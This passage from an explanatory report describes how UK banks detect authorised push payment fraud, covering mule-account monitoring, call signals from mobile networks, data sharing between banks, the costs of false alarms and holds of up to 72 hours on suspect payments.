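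Scammers often receive the money through a *mule*, a person or account that accepts stolen funds and passes them on. The sending bank may know only the mule's account number, while the receiving bank can see when the account opened, who else has paid into it and how quickly the money leaves. A new account that suddenly receives large sums from strangers is suspicious even if each sender looks honest.

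A fraudster can't rewrite an account's history but can recruit another mule, much as a card thief can switch to another card. The feature makes fraud harder but doesn't prevent it. Receiving-side monitoring was one of the most common improvements that firms reported to Frontier, and the falls of 52 to 94 percent described above are the best available evidence that such controls help. Those falls also reflect stricter account opening, extra staff and payment delays, so they don't show how much the model feature contributed.

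### Signs that someone is coaching the customer

A scammer may stay on the phone while the customer makes the transfer. A mobile network can detect that a call is in progress, but the bank's payment records do not show it. *Scams Signal* gives banks real-time information from mobile networks, and FICO's *UK Demonstrates Resilience in the Face of Relentless Social Engineering Tactics* (2026) reports that some UK banks use it to intervene before the money leaves. Neither FICO, which sells fraud-detection software, nor UK Finance gives a detection rate for *Scams Signal*.

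Information about calls would probably help far more with some scams than with others. In the first half of 2026, 58 percent of APP cases began online, while the 16 percent that began through phone calls or texts accounted for a third of losses. People also make genuine payments while talking to a relative or a builder. A scammer who learned about the feature could tell the customer to hang up before paying, although that would give the customer a moment to reconsider.

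Other tools look for unusual hesitation or movement in how a customer uses the app. BioCatch, which sells such tools and co-wrote a foreword to UK Finance's report, argues that they can detect anomalies even when the login is valid.

### Data shared between banks

No single bank sees the whole route of the stolen money. UK Finance's members exchanged more than 929,000 intelligence records in 2025, and the trade body credits them with saving £4.9 million, less than 1 percent of that year's APP losses. A separate system lets banks alert one another to a scam in time to freeze the money, but sending firms recovered only 16 percent of the value of refunded claims in Frontier's data.

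Firms told Frontier Economics that sharing information becomes useful only once many of them take part, and that small firms may pay more to join than they expect to gain. Attempts to make sharing compulsory have stalled. Sharing with companies outside banking could stop some scams earlier. UK Finance reports that in one test with a large online platform, shared intelligence increased detection of fraudulent adverts by 30 percent.

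### Measured gains and false alarms

The clearest result from a single firm comes from one that had not signed the voluntary code. It told Frontier that it had added new machine-learning models, held back risky payments, monitored incoming money more closely and made its name-check messages clearer. By its own measurement, its losses were around 50 percent lower than it had forecast, even though it handled many more payments. The firm introduced the changes together, so nobody can tell how much the models contributed.

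Frontier gives no false-alarm rates. It found that tighter controls had caused some delays and extra checks, mainly for customers sending money abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, and for customers whom firms considered vulnerable or suspected of being money mules. It found only limited evidence of wider harm.

Because this fraud is rare, even a model with a low false-alarm rate can block far more genuine payments than scams. In the rule's first year, about £116 of every £1 million sent over Faster Payments went to scams. Suppose a model catches half of that money and wrongly stops 0.1 percent of genuine payments by value. Out of £1 billion sent, it would stop £58,000 in scams and about £1 million in genuine payments, roughly 17 times as much.

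A bank can reduce the harm from these mistakes by delaying a payment instead of refusing it. UK firms can now hold a suspect payment for up to 72 hours (Mondaq, *Modernising UK Payments*, 2026). The delay gives staff time to talk to the customer, which firms told Frontier is often the only way to "break the spell". But it could also make a genuine house buyer wait three days for a deposit to arrive.
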